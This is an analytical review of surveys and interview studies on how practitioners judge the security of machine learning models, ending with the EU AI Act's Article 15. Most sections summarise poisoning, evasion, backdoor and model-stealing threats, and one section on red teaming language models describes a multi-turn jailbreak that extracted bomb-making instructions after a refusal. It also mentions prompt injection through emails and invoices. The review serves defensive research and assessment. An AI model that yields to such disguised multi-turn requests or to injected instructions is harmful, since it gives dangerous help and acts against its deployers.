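Academic researchers who survey practitioners usually publish the full questions, the number of people they excluded and the result of each statistical test, so their surveys are easier to check than most industry ones. The two main examples are old, however. *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) reports answers from 2020. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 139 practitioners, which came before the group's larger survey on access. Grosse and colleagues published the journal version in 2023. Neither survey included questions about prompt injection. They provide a baseline for what people knew about attacks on trained models, but little information about today's agents.

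### What counted as awareness

Boenisch and colleagues recruited participants through their institutes' websites, social media, and groups on Reddit and LinkedIn between July and October 2020, and did not pay them. Of the 1,471 people who clicked on the link, 94 finished the questionnaire. The researchers removed 11 students, which left 83 practitioners. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, mistakenly give the number as 72, perhaps because they subtracted the 11 students a second time.

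The researchers first ran a pilot study in which people described threats and defences in their own words. From the answers they drew up a list of four attacks and 14 defences. In the main study, participants marked each item as unfamiliar, familiar or already implemented. A factor analysis, which looks for a hidden quantity that would explain why answers to different questions rise and fall together, found one factor that accounted for 34 per cent of the variation. The researchers dropped five defences that did not follow this factor closely enough. They then rescaled each person's factor score F to run from 0 to 1:

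awareness = (F − lowest F) / (highest F − lowest F) = (F + 1.55) / 3.76

The median awareness score was 0.389, and Boenisch and colleagues call awareness "relatively low". The score can't show this, because the scale runs from the least aware respondent (0) to the most aware (1). If the most aware respondent had known less, everyone else's score would have been higher, even though their own knowledge was the same. Better evidence is that 24 per cent had never heard of any of the four attacks, even though the questionnaire explained each one.

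The score also measures familiarity with a mixed list. It includes access control, which any security engineer knows, but not adversarial training, a standard defence against evasion, because that was one of the five dropped items.

People who had worked with machine learning for longer scored higher, with a correlation of 0.36. With 83 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.53. People who built their own models or tools also scored higher than those who only applied existing ones. Academic degree, company size and the sensitivity of the data made no significant difference. Most participants had learned about security through practice (61 of 83) or self-study (56), and only 25 at university.

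Awareness had almost no correlation (0.073) with how important respondents thought it was to secure their models. About 65 per cent called it important or very important, but the survey's introduction said it was about security, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

Between 10 and 20 per cent of participants had "implemented" each attack, but it is unclear what "implemented" means, which makes the result hard to use. In their results, Boenisch and colleagues take it to mean that participants had carried out the attack, for instance to test a defence. In their description of the questionnaire, however, they write that they asked whether participants had put defences against the attack in place.

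### Twenty-four circumventions, five attacks on models

Grosse and colleagues recruited mostly through direct messages in online communities and did not pay participants. Up to 35 of their 139 respondents may have been academics with no industry experience. Of all respondents, 82 per cent reported knowledge of machine learning, 34.5 per cent of security and 28.7 per cent of adversarial machine learning. Only 17.3 per cent reported all three. The survey defined knowledge as having taken a lecture or intensive course in the subject, so it missed people who had taught themselves, as most of Boenisch and colleagues' participants had.

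The questionnaire asked whether respondents had ever experienced a "circumvention" of their AI systems. Twenty-four people (17.3 per cent) said yes and described the most severe case.

| What the reply described | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Other conventional attack, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| No details, or too vague to classify | 9 |

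Only five replies, 3.6 per cent of the sample, therefore described an attack on a model. Two of the three evasion cases concerned self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused this on purpose. In the third, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. One of the two respondents who reported poisoning said only that somebody had retrained systems to give false outputs. The other described an attack by insiders, as in the case of the insurer's bribed adjuster. Employees of a partner company who labelled the training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

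Two people reported a clear attack on a model, if we count only the job seekers and the labellers. Including all five replies and the nine unclear ones raises the number to 14, or 10 per cent. Even that might be too low, because respondents described only their most severe case, and eight of them had experienced more than four cases. Someone who had seen both a data breach and a poisoned dataset might have mentioned only the breach.

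Respondents reported some attacks in answers to other questions. When asked about membership inference, one respondent described users who tested different comments to learn what triggered a spam filter and shared the results. This is evasion, and a survey that relied on respondents to name their attacks would have misclassified it.

The question set no time limit, so none of these figures is a rate of attack. For the next 12 months, 17.2 per cent of respondents rated their risk of an attack as high or very high, and 49.6 per cent rated it as low or very low.

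### An invented threat and the reasons for dismissing real ones

Grosse and colleagues then described five attacks without naming them and asked respondents how relevant each was to their work. They also made up a sixth threat, in which a pattern in the training data deletes a model that has not been trained yet. This tested whether people would call anything relevant if it sounded technical enough.

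Respondents' concern about the invented threat averaged 0.26, compared with 1.71 to 2.37 for the real attacks, although some respondents did report high concern about it. Tiredness alone can't explain the low score, because the invented threat was fourth of the six in the questionnaire and the two real attacks after it scored much higher. Tiredness may help explain why poisoning scored highest, since Grosse and colleagues could not vary the order and poisoning always came first. In the main text, they treat the result as confirmation that companies fear poisoning most, but in the appendix they suggest tiredness as an explanation.

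Respondents also gave reasons for their ratings. The numbers in the table show how many replies gave each reason.

| Attack | Most common reason for calling it relevant | Most common reasons for calling it irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | It matters in this application (10) | Outsiders can't reach the data (14); it doesn't fit the use case (9) |
| Evasion | It would harm the model's performance (11) | Outsiders can't reach the inputs (11); it doesn't fit the use case (10) |
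| Membership inference | It would be a data breach (21) | It doesn't fit the use case (10); the data is not sensitive (9) |
| Model stealing | It would cost the firm intellectual property (8) | It doesn't fit the use case (13); outsiders can't query the model (7) |

Each reason for dismissing an attack is a small threat model, and some of them are sound. A respondent whose firm collected all its training data in its own clinical studies had good reason to think outsiders would struggle to poison it. Others are weaker. Some respondents dismissed model stealing because they replaced their models so often that a copy would soon be out of date, but an attacker could use even a slightly outdated copy to prepare evasion attacks. Another argued that attackers would know the model anyway because it would run on devices in the field. For the insurer, whose classifier runs on adjusters' tablets, the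 same fact would be a reason to take several attacks more seriously.

Some respondents also misunderstood the attacks. In five replies about evasion, respondents discussed training data, and in six they called evasion relevant but did not regard it as a security problem. A rating of "irrelevant" can therefore mean that the respondent examined the system and ruled the attack out, or that they misunderstood the attack.

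### Who puts defences in place

Grosse and colleagues also counted how many of seven approaches each organisation used: documentation, guidelines, mitigations, fail-safe plans, a human in the loop, incident response and security testing. Past circumventions (p = 0.012), a higher expected risk of attack (p = 0.013) and greater AI maturity (p = 0.004) predicted a higher count, but company size did not. Maturity here means how far the organisation had got with deploying models, whereas IANS used the word for the quality of a security programme.

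Some organisations probably start to defend themselves after an attack, but those with incident response and security testing are also more likely to notice a circumvention. The count doesn't measure how well an organisation is protected, because a page of documentation adds as much to it as a full programme of security tests.

No factor in the questionnaire, including sector, company size and AI maturity, predicted who had experienced a circumvention. Only 24 respondents reported one, so weak or moderate relationships could have gone undetected.

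### Does knowledge lead to concern?

The 40 respondents who had taken a course in adversarial machine learning rated all five real attacks as more relevant than the other 99 did.

| Threat | Course (40) | No course (99) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2.88 | 2.17 | 0.71 |
| Evasion | 2.65 | 1.73 | 0.92 |
| Backdoor | 2.38 | 1.51 | 0.87 |
| Membership inference | 2.40 | 1.42 | 0.98 |
| Model stealing | 2.35 | 1.44 | 0.91 |
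| Invented threat | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.37 |

The gaps are statistically significant for the real attacks but not for the invented threat (p = 0.33). The group that had taken a course also used more of the seven approaches, an average of 3.45 against 2.72. The evidence for this difference is less certain because the p-value is 0.0024 in the main text but 0.05 in the appendix.

Nobody tested the respondents' systems, so we can't tell whether those who had taken a course judged their risk more accurately or were only more worried. The most natural explanation is that their knowledge helped them recognize real risks, since someone who knows how little access a membership inference attack needs will see that it could work on their own model.

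Another possibility is that training primes people to worry. After a day of watching a lecturer demonstrate successful attacks, people may overrate the threat. The course made little difference to the rating of the invented threat, which seems to count against this explanation. However, with groups of this size the true gap could be anything from about −0.3 to 1.1, a range that includes the gaps for all the real attacks. Trained people may also recognise that the invented threat is impossible while still overrating every attack that is possible.

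Worry could also lead people to seek out training, which Grosse and colleagues acknowledge as a chicken-and-egg problem. A respondent's job could explain both the worry and the training. Respondents at IT security companies rated backdoors, evasion and membership inference as more relevant than other respondents did, and their employers may be more likely to send them on courses.

The scoring could also explain why people who had taken a course had a higher average. Respondents could answer "I don't know" or say that they did not understand the threat, and Grosse and colleagues included these replies in the averages. The spread of the scores suggests that they ranked these replies below "irrelevant". People who had taken a course would presumably give such answers less often, which would raise their average even if they were no more concerned than anyone else. This explanation would also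 fit the result for the invented threat, which no course could have helped them to understand.

The course-takers did not rate their own risk of attack in the coming year as significantly higher (p = 0.25). "Concern" in this study means that people thought an attack was relevant to their work, which they can think without expecting one. People can also believe that security matters a great deal without being able to name a single attack, which may be why Boenisch and colleagues found no link between awareness and the importance people gave to security.

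### Twelve professionals and fifteen students

Kakkad and colleagues returned to the question with two small studies. For the first, they recruited 12 professionals through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university alumni platform, and paid them $5 each for an online survey. They had five hypotheses:

- Background in security, machine learning or privacy influences concern about attacks on models.
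- Professionals learn about these attacks from capture-the-flag contests, in which players solve security puzzles to reveal a hidden string, the "flag".
- Industry policies follow good security practice for these attacks.
- Non-technical factors, such as ethics and money, matter when firms adopt defences.
- Technical factors, such as the model's accuracy, matter too.

Kakkad and colleagues found no support for the second and third hypotheses. None of the 12 respondents mentioned capture-the-flag contests as a source, and five had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects. The answers were consistent with the fourth and fifth hypotheses, and respondents rated ethics and accuracy most important.

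They report that the first hypothesis held for work experience in security, education in security and education in privacy, but not for a background in machine learning. This would support the link between knowledge and concern, but the analysis has two serious problems. One is that the answers in their tables are about how relevant security is to machine learning, not about concern over attacks.

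The other problem is statistical. Fisher's exact test, which they used, asks how often chance would produce a result at least as unlikely as the one observed. To answer this, one has to add up the probabilities of all such results. Kakkad and colleagues calculated only the probability of the exact result they got, which is usually much smaller. Their published tables give the following p-values when the test is done in full:

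| Background | Reported value | p-value from the full test |
|---|---|---|
| Work experience in security | 0.017 | 0.80 |
| Education in security | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Education in privacy | 0.001 | 0.73 |

None of the p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but with only 12 people, this doesn't show that background makes no difference. The study therefore doesn't resolve the question any further than Grosse and colleagues did.

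The second study had 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University, all "security or CTF enthusiasts", who each received $50. They tried two 15-minute challenges. In the first, they typed sentences into a model that learned from its users until it classified six products with enough confidence. In the second, they had to poison a bakery's chatbot so that it would mistake one cookie for another product. Twelve students solved the first challenge and none solved the second.

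Kakkad and colleagues hypothesized that whether students liked contests as a way to learn would be related to their field of study and to their past use of contests. They report a link with field of study, with a value of 0.006, but the full test gives about 0.07. They found no link with past use, and could not have found one, because 14 of the 15 students had already used contest platforms.

The students also answered some questions both before and after the challenges. Afterwards, more of them disagreed with the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated, and they were more positive about contests as a way to learn about machine learning. Asking the same people twice is better than a single survey, but the study had no comparison group, and students who have just spent half an hour on a machine learning security puzzle can easily guess which answer the researchers hope for.

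### A test that would separate the explanations

A better study would start with practitioners who have applied for a course in adversarial machine learning. The researchers would randomly assign them to take it now or six months later. Both groups would rate the same attacks on the same few systems before the first course and again some months after it. Testers would already have attacked these systems, so the researchers would know which attacks worked. The researchers would also survey colleagues who had not applied, and would count "I don't understand" separately from the ratings.

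The main measure would be how well people tell real risks from false ones:

discernment = average concern about attacks that work − average concern about attacks that don't

Evasion by repeated queries, for instance, works on the insurer's app if it has an unlimited "instant estimate" button, but not if it accepts only one photo per policy. Someone who has learned to judge risk should worry about this attack only in the first version.

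| Explanation | What the study would find |
|---|---|
| Knowledge reveals real risk | The course raises discernment |
| Training primes worry | The course raises concern about both kinds of attack equally |
| Worried people seek training | Applicants are more worried than their colleagues before the course, and the course changes little |
| Trained people understand the questions better | The course reduces "I don't understand" answers, but hardly changes the ratings of people who understood from the start |

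More than one explanation could be true, and the study would show roughly how much each contributes. It would not need to be very large. The gaps that Grosse and colleagues found for real attacks are a little over half a standard deviation, and about 64 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The study would therefore need 128 applicants, plus the comparison group of colleagues. The harder part would be persuading half the applicants to wait six months for the course.

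## Interviews: why practitioners cannot judge the security of their models

An interviewer can ask why somebody considers evasion irrelevant to their work and follow up if the answer makes no sense, whereas a questionnaire may record only the opinion. Seven studies published since 2020 draw on interviews with well over a hundred people who build, protect or test AI systems. Their accounts suggest six causes of poor judgement about a model's security: missing knowledge, missing tools, split responsibility, dependence on suppliers, weak incentives, and questions that no available test can answer.

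### Twenty-eight organisations in 2020

Kumar and colleagues interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for protecting the infrastructure at each of 28 organisations, though in some places one person did both jobs. They based their list of twelve gaps in security engineering on these interviews. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees and ten were in cybersecurity, so this group should have been better prepared than most.

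According to the paper's introduction, 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their models. The figure in the findings is 22 of 25, which leaves out three government organisations that did not answer the question satisfactorily. The introduction probably counts those three as lacking tools. The difference hardly matters, since both figures are just under 90 per cent.

Each organisation also picked the attack that would harm it most. Ten chose poisoning, six model stealing, four model inversion, four backdoors, three membership inference and two adversarial examples. Both these choices and the paper's breakdown by sector add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, so Kumar and colleagues may have counted one organisation twice. One extra vote would not change poisoning's lead, but it could matter for the smaller groups.

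Only five of the 28 claimed a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst said that the main threats were targeted phishing emails and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic". These priorities were defensible, since few real attacks were on record in 2020, but they don't explain why people who did think about such attacks often misjudged them.

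### Attacks pictured as break-ins

For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees to find out how practitioners picture an attack. Each participant drew the steps from raw data to finished product and discussed where an attacker might strike. The interviewers then described specific attacks and asked how each might apply. The paper gives the interview dates as April to July 2019 but also reports that the interviews were held online because of the COVID-19 pandemic, so the year is probably wrong.

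Several participants described attacks on the model as if they were conventional computer break-ins. One said that evasion would require knowing which keys the company used. Another thought that membership inference would require logging in to the company's computers, although an attacker can attempt it through an ordinary query interface. A third took "backdoor" to mean a malicious Python library. A fourth believed that a poisoner would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure, although the attack could arrive in data that users uploaded.

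A company can lose its model through a failure of either kind of security, so mixing the two is not always a mistake. But it is a mistake to rule out an attack because nobody could break in. Eleven participants mentioned data breaches but only three mentioned membership inference, which can reveal private information without a breach.

Participants were also unclear about what protected them. Nine of the 15 believed they had techniques in place that worked as defences. Several had people check the model's work, or retrained the model on difficult cases, for reasons unrelated to attackers. A company can easily lose this accidental protection. If the motor insurer's adjusters review large claims only to catch the classifier's mistakes on ordinary photos, a manager may drop the review once the classifier makes fewer of them, without realising that the review also stopped fraud.

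Self-reported knowledge was a poor guide to understanding. One participant who claimed to know a lot about adversarial machine learning associated poisoning only with neural networks, although it also works on other kinds of model. Another claimed no knowledge of security but correctly described model stealing as sending a model 100,000 images, collecting the results and training a new model on them.

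### Why the subject never came up

In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) looked for the reasons behind such gaps. They recruited 21 data scientists and engineers through the freelancing platform Upwork and paid them $89 each. The job offer did not mention security, so it should not have attracted only people interested in the subject. Nearly half of the participants did not know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place.

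The researchers divide the obstacles into three groups, based on whether practitioners ever come across the subject (exposure), can tell how vulnerable their own system is (assessment), and can put a defence in place (implementation).

A data scientist who worked on summarising clients' contracts illustrates the exposure problem. This participant knew that data needed protection but, after hearing the interviewer's definition, said that the idea of security problems in the model itself was completely new to them. The participant also found academic papers hard to use because the papers skipped the basics, and had to read them three or four times.

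Participants learned what their projects, degrees and employers' compliance courses required, which rarely included attacks on models. The company courses covered passwords and phishing. Several participants had heard of adversarial machine learning only by chance, from podcasts or social media. The three who had encountered it at university could each name a threat but could not describe a specific defence.

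One interviewed engineer worked at a contracting company that let outsiders query its models through an interface. Anyone who can send queries can search for adversarial examples, but the engineer thought an attacker could use them only after getting deep into the company's servers, and so considered the danger small. Mink and colleagues conclude that the system was vulnerable, but nobody attacked it, so the interview shows only that the engineer's reason for feeling safe was wrong.

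Security staff may lack knowledge of machine learning. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with people in security operations, who watch an organisation's systems for signs of attack, about using language models in their work. After participants had named the difficulties they could think of, the interviewers showed them five risks specific to language models, such as a gradual decline in performance as conditions change. They did this because security experts who are not machine learning experts might not think of such risks.

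### Tests without an attacker

Most of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed tested their models for accuracy, but only one had checked a model for adversarial weaknesses before release. None monitored deployed models for adversarial attacks.

One data scientist did something close to red teaming by inviting colleagues to give a newly built model any input they could and promising a treat to whoever broke it. People who try odd inputs by hand will find some failures, but they are unlikely to find a weakness that takes an algorithm and a thousand queries to find. The team described its testing as extensive, so a lack of time cannot fully explain why it left out deliberate attacks.

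Ordinary monitoring might catch an attack by accident. The contracting company compared its current data with data from a month earlier, which could reveal clumsy poisoning but would miss one altered photo among thousands of genuine ones.

When asked how they would defend a model, many participants said they would look for a ready-made tool in a popular Python package or on their cloud platform, but none of them knew of one. Several existed, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, so the problem was partly that participants had not heard of them. However, someone using a free attack library must still choose a realistic attacker and interpret the result, and one participant said that reproducing the results of research papers was never straightforward.

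In *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) report similar complaints from interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, whom they recruited through their own networks. Eight said they lacked tools to assess AI, including four of the six who worked in IT infrastructure or cybersecurity. The interviews covered trustworthy AI in general, so some of the eight may have wanted tools to measure bias rather than test security.

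In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who carried out red teaming of generative AI or worked closely with it. They report that 11 of 15 red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on those available, which participants called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Much of the work was looking for harmful content, which a tool can't recognise without interpreting its meaning. Checking whether an agent has leaked a planted string is easier to automate, so the same people might have more trust in a tool that does this.

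### A job that belongs to nobody

The implementation problem that Mink and colleagues describe is clearest in the account of an engineer with 14 years' experience in logistics prediction and text analysis. The engineer regarded defending the model as the security programmer's job, and said project schedules were so short that nobody had the time or energy to develop defences. Clients might accept a less accurate but better protected model, the engineer thought, but only if the threat could make the whole project collapse.

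Other participants assigned the job to web developers, the IT department or the owner of the company. In the study by Bieringer and colleagues, 4 of the 15 participants also assigned responsibility for dealing with attacks on models to others, such as the client or another team. Each answer is reasonable on its own, since most companies have a security team, but the people named may not know that anyone is relying on them.

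One manager in banking, whose clients could query models trained on sensitive financial data, felt safe because the security team was the first line of defence. The manager also said that the security team and the manager's own team had never worked on a project together. A firewall will not stop a client with a valid account from trying to extract information about the training data. Mink and colleagues write that only defences made for such attacks would protect the data. This is slightly overstated, because a cap on queries is an ordinary control and makes some of these attacks harder. However, the security team would first have to learn that the models needed a cap.

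Members of machine learning teams also knew little about each other's work. Some data scientists did not know how colleagues gathered or protected the data, and a data engineer did not know which models would use it. The scientist who summarised contracts trained on whatever the client sent. An attacker can exploit these gaps because poisoned data enters at one stage and does its damage at another, as in the garage owner's attack.

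Practitioners can have a broad view of their system and still lack a good threat model. Most of the participants in the study by Bieringer and colleagues described their projects as a chain of steps, and six described more than one use of machine learning in the same project. This view is more realistic than the isolated models in much academic research. Yet one of them, asked for a specific threat, replied that threats were everywhere, inside and outside the company, which is too vague to test.

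McCormack and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals. Ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and three said their companies had formed AI councils or steering committees. Some departments saw compliance as paperwork that distracted from their real work and that somebody else should do. A committee can help only if it gives a named person the authority to follow a problem across departments.

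### Faith in suppliers

Of the 28 organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed, 16 built their models with standard frameworks, ten bought machine learning as a service, and two built everything themselves. Because large companies publish popular frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, many security analysts assumed that the algorithms in them had already been shown to withstand adversarial attacks. That assumption is sensible for ordinary library code, which behaves much the same for every customer, but it fails for a trained model, whose behaviour also depends on training data that the framework's publisher has never seen.

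One respondent who used machine learning as a service expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. None of the 28 organisations chose a supply chain attack as the most harmful, although 26 of them depended on outside frameworks or services. Each could choose only one attack, so some may still have worried about suppliers, but the result fits the trust that respondents expressed.

Later interviews suggest that practitioners were more doubtful but no better able to check. Ten of the 15 participants in McCormack and colleagues' study said they had to have "blind faith" in third parties' compliance. Some felt that they could not tell whether a supplier's governance was sound even by visiting its premises.

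Some participants doubted the value of existing certificates. Three thought that standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) were no longer enough and wanted real-time technical assessments. Two wanted certificates based on measurements. Another two, both in IT infrastructure or cybersecurity, described financial pressure on auditors to approve the companies that pay them. In some cases, auditors reportedly discussed compliance with a company before publishing their official findings, which gave it a chance to influence the result. These accusations are serious, but they come from a few people who named no cases, so they do not show how common these practices are.

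The insurer is in much the same position with its assistant. It can ask the language-model provider for a certificate and a list of security measures, but it cannot inspect the training data or the weights. It can test how the finished assistant handles invoices. A provider's test of the model alone would not show this, because the provider does not know which tools and permissions the insurer has added.

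### Reasons not to look

People who attack AI systems for a living should be the least likely to lack security knowledge, so interviews with them help show what else makes a model's security hard to judge.

One outsourced red teamer told Ren and colleagues about testing weather-prediction software. The team first made the system produce invented disaster reports, which the client's leaders liked enough to consider using for publicity. The testers then reached the system's back end and paused the sensors that supplied its data. The defenders could not repair the flaw, which lay in the system's architecture, and furious leaders ordered the team to stop. The testers had the skill and access to find a serious weakness, but the organisation did not want the result.

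Timing made such conflicts more likely. Eleven participants said red teaming began only after developers had built the product, and four said it sometimes began just before release. Findings that require a new design are most expensive to address at that stage. In another project, the boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

Organisations can also choose tests that suit them. Two participants worked from lists of restricted words, one with four to five thousand terms, and checked only whether the system would produce any of them. A system could pass this test and still follow instructions in a stranger's email. An engineer at an e-commerce company explained that the company did not want to be the least compliant in its industry but was content to be the second least, because regulators would not single it out.

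Staffing showed how little weight some organisations gave to finding problems. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

Pay can have the same effect. According to McCormack and colleagues, some employees' bonuses depended on company goals such as obtaining a certificate. Those employees lose money if they report a weakness that delays the certificate.

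Practitioners also gave ordinary business reasons for not acting. A defence contractor told Mink and colleagues that proper protection would take three or four very expensive specialists and millions of dollars a year. An analyst said a bank would reject a defence that made its model less accurate, because errors cost the bank money. Forgoing a defence for either reason could be right for a particular system, but a company that has never assessed its model cannot know whether the defence would cost more than the attacks it prevents.

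Seven of the 15 participants in the study by Bieringer and colleagues doubted that real attackers had the motive or the ability to attack. One who worked in medicine could not see what anyone would gain from fooling the model. This can be a sound conclusion, since some models are not worth attacking. Another participant, whose company let people upload images, dismissed poisoning because the company had not observed much of it. This reasoning is weaker, because the company could have missed attacks if nobody was looking for them.

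One participant, who worked in cybersecurity, had seen many cases of common criminals committing partly automated fraud by exploiting gaps in AI or in the processes around it. The participant thought these criminals had probably never heard the term "adversarial machine learning". A search for sophisticated, textbook attacks might miss this kind of fraud.

### Questions that no available test settles

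Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of prompts for attacking language models. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry. The study excluded projects on security exploits, so participants mostly tried to make models produce harmful text. Their two main difficulties would also arise in a test for prompt injection.

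One reason practitioners cannot judge the security of their models is that they cannot test everything an attacker might try. A participant pointed out that an attacker can use any combination of text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. Most are nonsense, but nobody has a list of the ones that matter. Another participant said that no collection of attacks could ever be called representative, because people keep inventing new ones.

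Existing prompt collections can also look more varied than they are. Participants found that many prompts in two widely used sets, AdvBench and BeaverTails, were rewordings of the same request. Nineteen of the 22 participants had studied only single messages. One of the other three had found that a model may refuse an open request for bomb-making instructions but give them after a longer conversation that hides the purpose.

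The other difficulty is deciding what counts as a successful attack. The same prompt may work on one model and fail on another, or work once and then never again. A reply may begin with a refusal and continue with the forbidden information. A model may also answer a request for bomb-making instructions with fiction that would not help anyone build a bomb. One participant removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a standard test set, because he disagreed with their labels.

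These decisions can change the result a great deal. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 prompts and gets 60 clearly harmful replies and 40 that mix a refusal with some harmful detail. The attack success rate is 6 per cent if the mixed replies don't count and 10 per cent if they do, so two honest testers could report different figures for the same model.

Better definitions could solve most of this second problem. The insurer can decide in advance that an attack succeeds if the assistant pays the wrong account, reveals another customer's data or writes a false grade into a closed claim. However, more skilled testers and better tools would reduce but not remove the uncertainty about coverage, and some backdoors resist every practical test.

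An engineer interviewed by Kumar and colleagues did not expect any system to be immune, but wanted to know how it was likely to perform, how it might fail and what the worst outcome would be. The worst outcome is often the easiest to establish, because it depends on what the system is allowed to do. If ordinary software stops the insurer's assistant from paying more than £2,000 on any claim, the insurer knows the most it can lose on one claim through the assistant, even if it cannot estimate how often an attack would work.

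### What training and money could change

The causes call for different remedies, and spending more on security would not help equally with all of them.

| Cause | What training could do | What money could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Correct false beliefs about the access an attacker needs | Pay for courses and for time to study | Attacks that no course covers yet |
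| Missing tools | Teach staff which tools exist and how to read their results | Adapt tools to the system and hire skilled testers | Weaknesses the tools don't look for |
| Split responsibility | Show teams how an attack can pass between them | Pay for an owner's time | Managers still have to name the owner |
| Dependence on suppliers | Help buyers ask better questions | Buy access or a right to test, if the supplier offers one | Suppliers that refuse |
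| Weak incentives | Very little | Cover the cost of delays and reward useful findings | Pressure to release and to pass |
| Questions no test settles | Teach people to report uncertainty | Pay for a wider search and for limits on damage | Attacks that nobody has thought of |

Lack of knowledge looks like the easiest cause to address. When Mink and colleagues explained adversarial machine learning at the end of their interviews, several participants misunderstood what an attacker needs or which defences work until they discussed it in detail. This suggests that some of the worst errors can be corrected without a long course, although the interviewers did not check whether the new understanding lasted or led to a test.

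Naming an owner may cost even less, although somebody has to give up control over part of the system. Incentives are harder to change with a larger budget alone. An insurer that doubles its testing budget but still tests in the last week before release will find more problems when nobody wants to hear about them. Running some tests earlier could help more than buying extra ones at the end.

One cause can also hide another. A data scientist who has never heard of poisoning will not notice that no one is responsible for preventing it. After good training, the same person may be held back by the division between teams, then by the supplier's refusal to share data, then by the release date. Training could therefore look like a failure if the company counted only the defences it had installed.

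### Who the interviews leave out

These studies are better for identifying causes than for counting them. Mink and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how common each obstacle was. None of their 21 participants monitored models for attacks, but even if the sample had been random, that result would be compatible with up to about 13 per cent of practitioners doing so. Ten out of 15 people had "blind faith" in third parties, which in a random sample would be compatible with a true share of about 38 to 88 per cent.

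Interviewers often stop when new conversations no longer bring up new themes. This is sensible, but it does not prove that they have found every theme. If one practitioner in ten would mention a certain obstacle, there is about a 21 per cent chance that none of 15 randomly chosen practitioners would mention it. A sample drawn from one kind of workplace could miss it much more often.

The interviews also record what practitioners believe prevents them from assessing their models' security. An engineer who blames a lack of time might still not test for attacks if given another month. To find out, researchers would have to give some teams more time, a tool or a named person responsible for security, and compare their work with that of similar teams that got no help.

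None of the samples was random, and the people missing from them may differ from those who took part. Mink and colleagues' sample included freelancers. Ren and colleagues found some of their participants through earlier ones, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 16 people from industry, but 13 did not take part. Two multinational companies turned down Bieringer and colleagues after internal risk assessments. Companies that cautious about outsiders may have some of the best-protected models, or weaknesses they would rather not discuss.

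## What standards, laws and outside auditors ask an assessment to show

Several practitioners in those interviews doubted existing certificates and wanted ones based on measurements. What a certificate proves about a model depends on the evidence the certifier must see. A rule may require an organisation to follow a process, keep a document, run a named test or reach a measured result. An organisation can follow the process and keep the document without anyone attacking the model. It can also run the test, score badly and still comply, unless the rule sets a pass mark.

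### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which could seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The European Commission's summary, *Article 15*, treats errors, faults and inconsistencies separately from attacks. Machine learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both, so a "robustness test report" may cover problems such as blurred photos without covering attacks.

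The cybersecurity paragraph of the EU AI Act's *Article 15*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Providers must, "where appropriate", take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control them. The article specifies no test and sets no maximum attack success rate. It requires providers to declare figures only for accuracy. Its paragraph on measuring performance mentions only accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". A separate annex requires signed and dated test reports and a description of the cybersecurity measures.

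*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. One uncertainty is who counts as an attacker. The duty concerns "unauthorised third parties", a term that fits the garage owner better than the bribed adjuster, who works for the insurer.

The motor insurer may have no duty under Article 15. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* lists credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance among the high-risk uses. The lender's default model is therefore covered, but a system that assesses car damage and pays garages probably isn't. The Act classifies systems by the harm they could do to people, so a system that is easy to defraud can fall outside the high-risk rules.

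An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, also gave the lender more time. It took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* adds that the rules will apply to most systems already in service only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A lender that launched its model in November 2027 and made no significant changes to its design could therefore not be subject to them.

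### The standard that would define "appropriate"

Lawmakers left the detail to harmonised standards. If a provider follows one that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. According to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August, and the lack of standards was one reason for the Omnibus.

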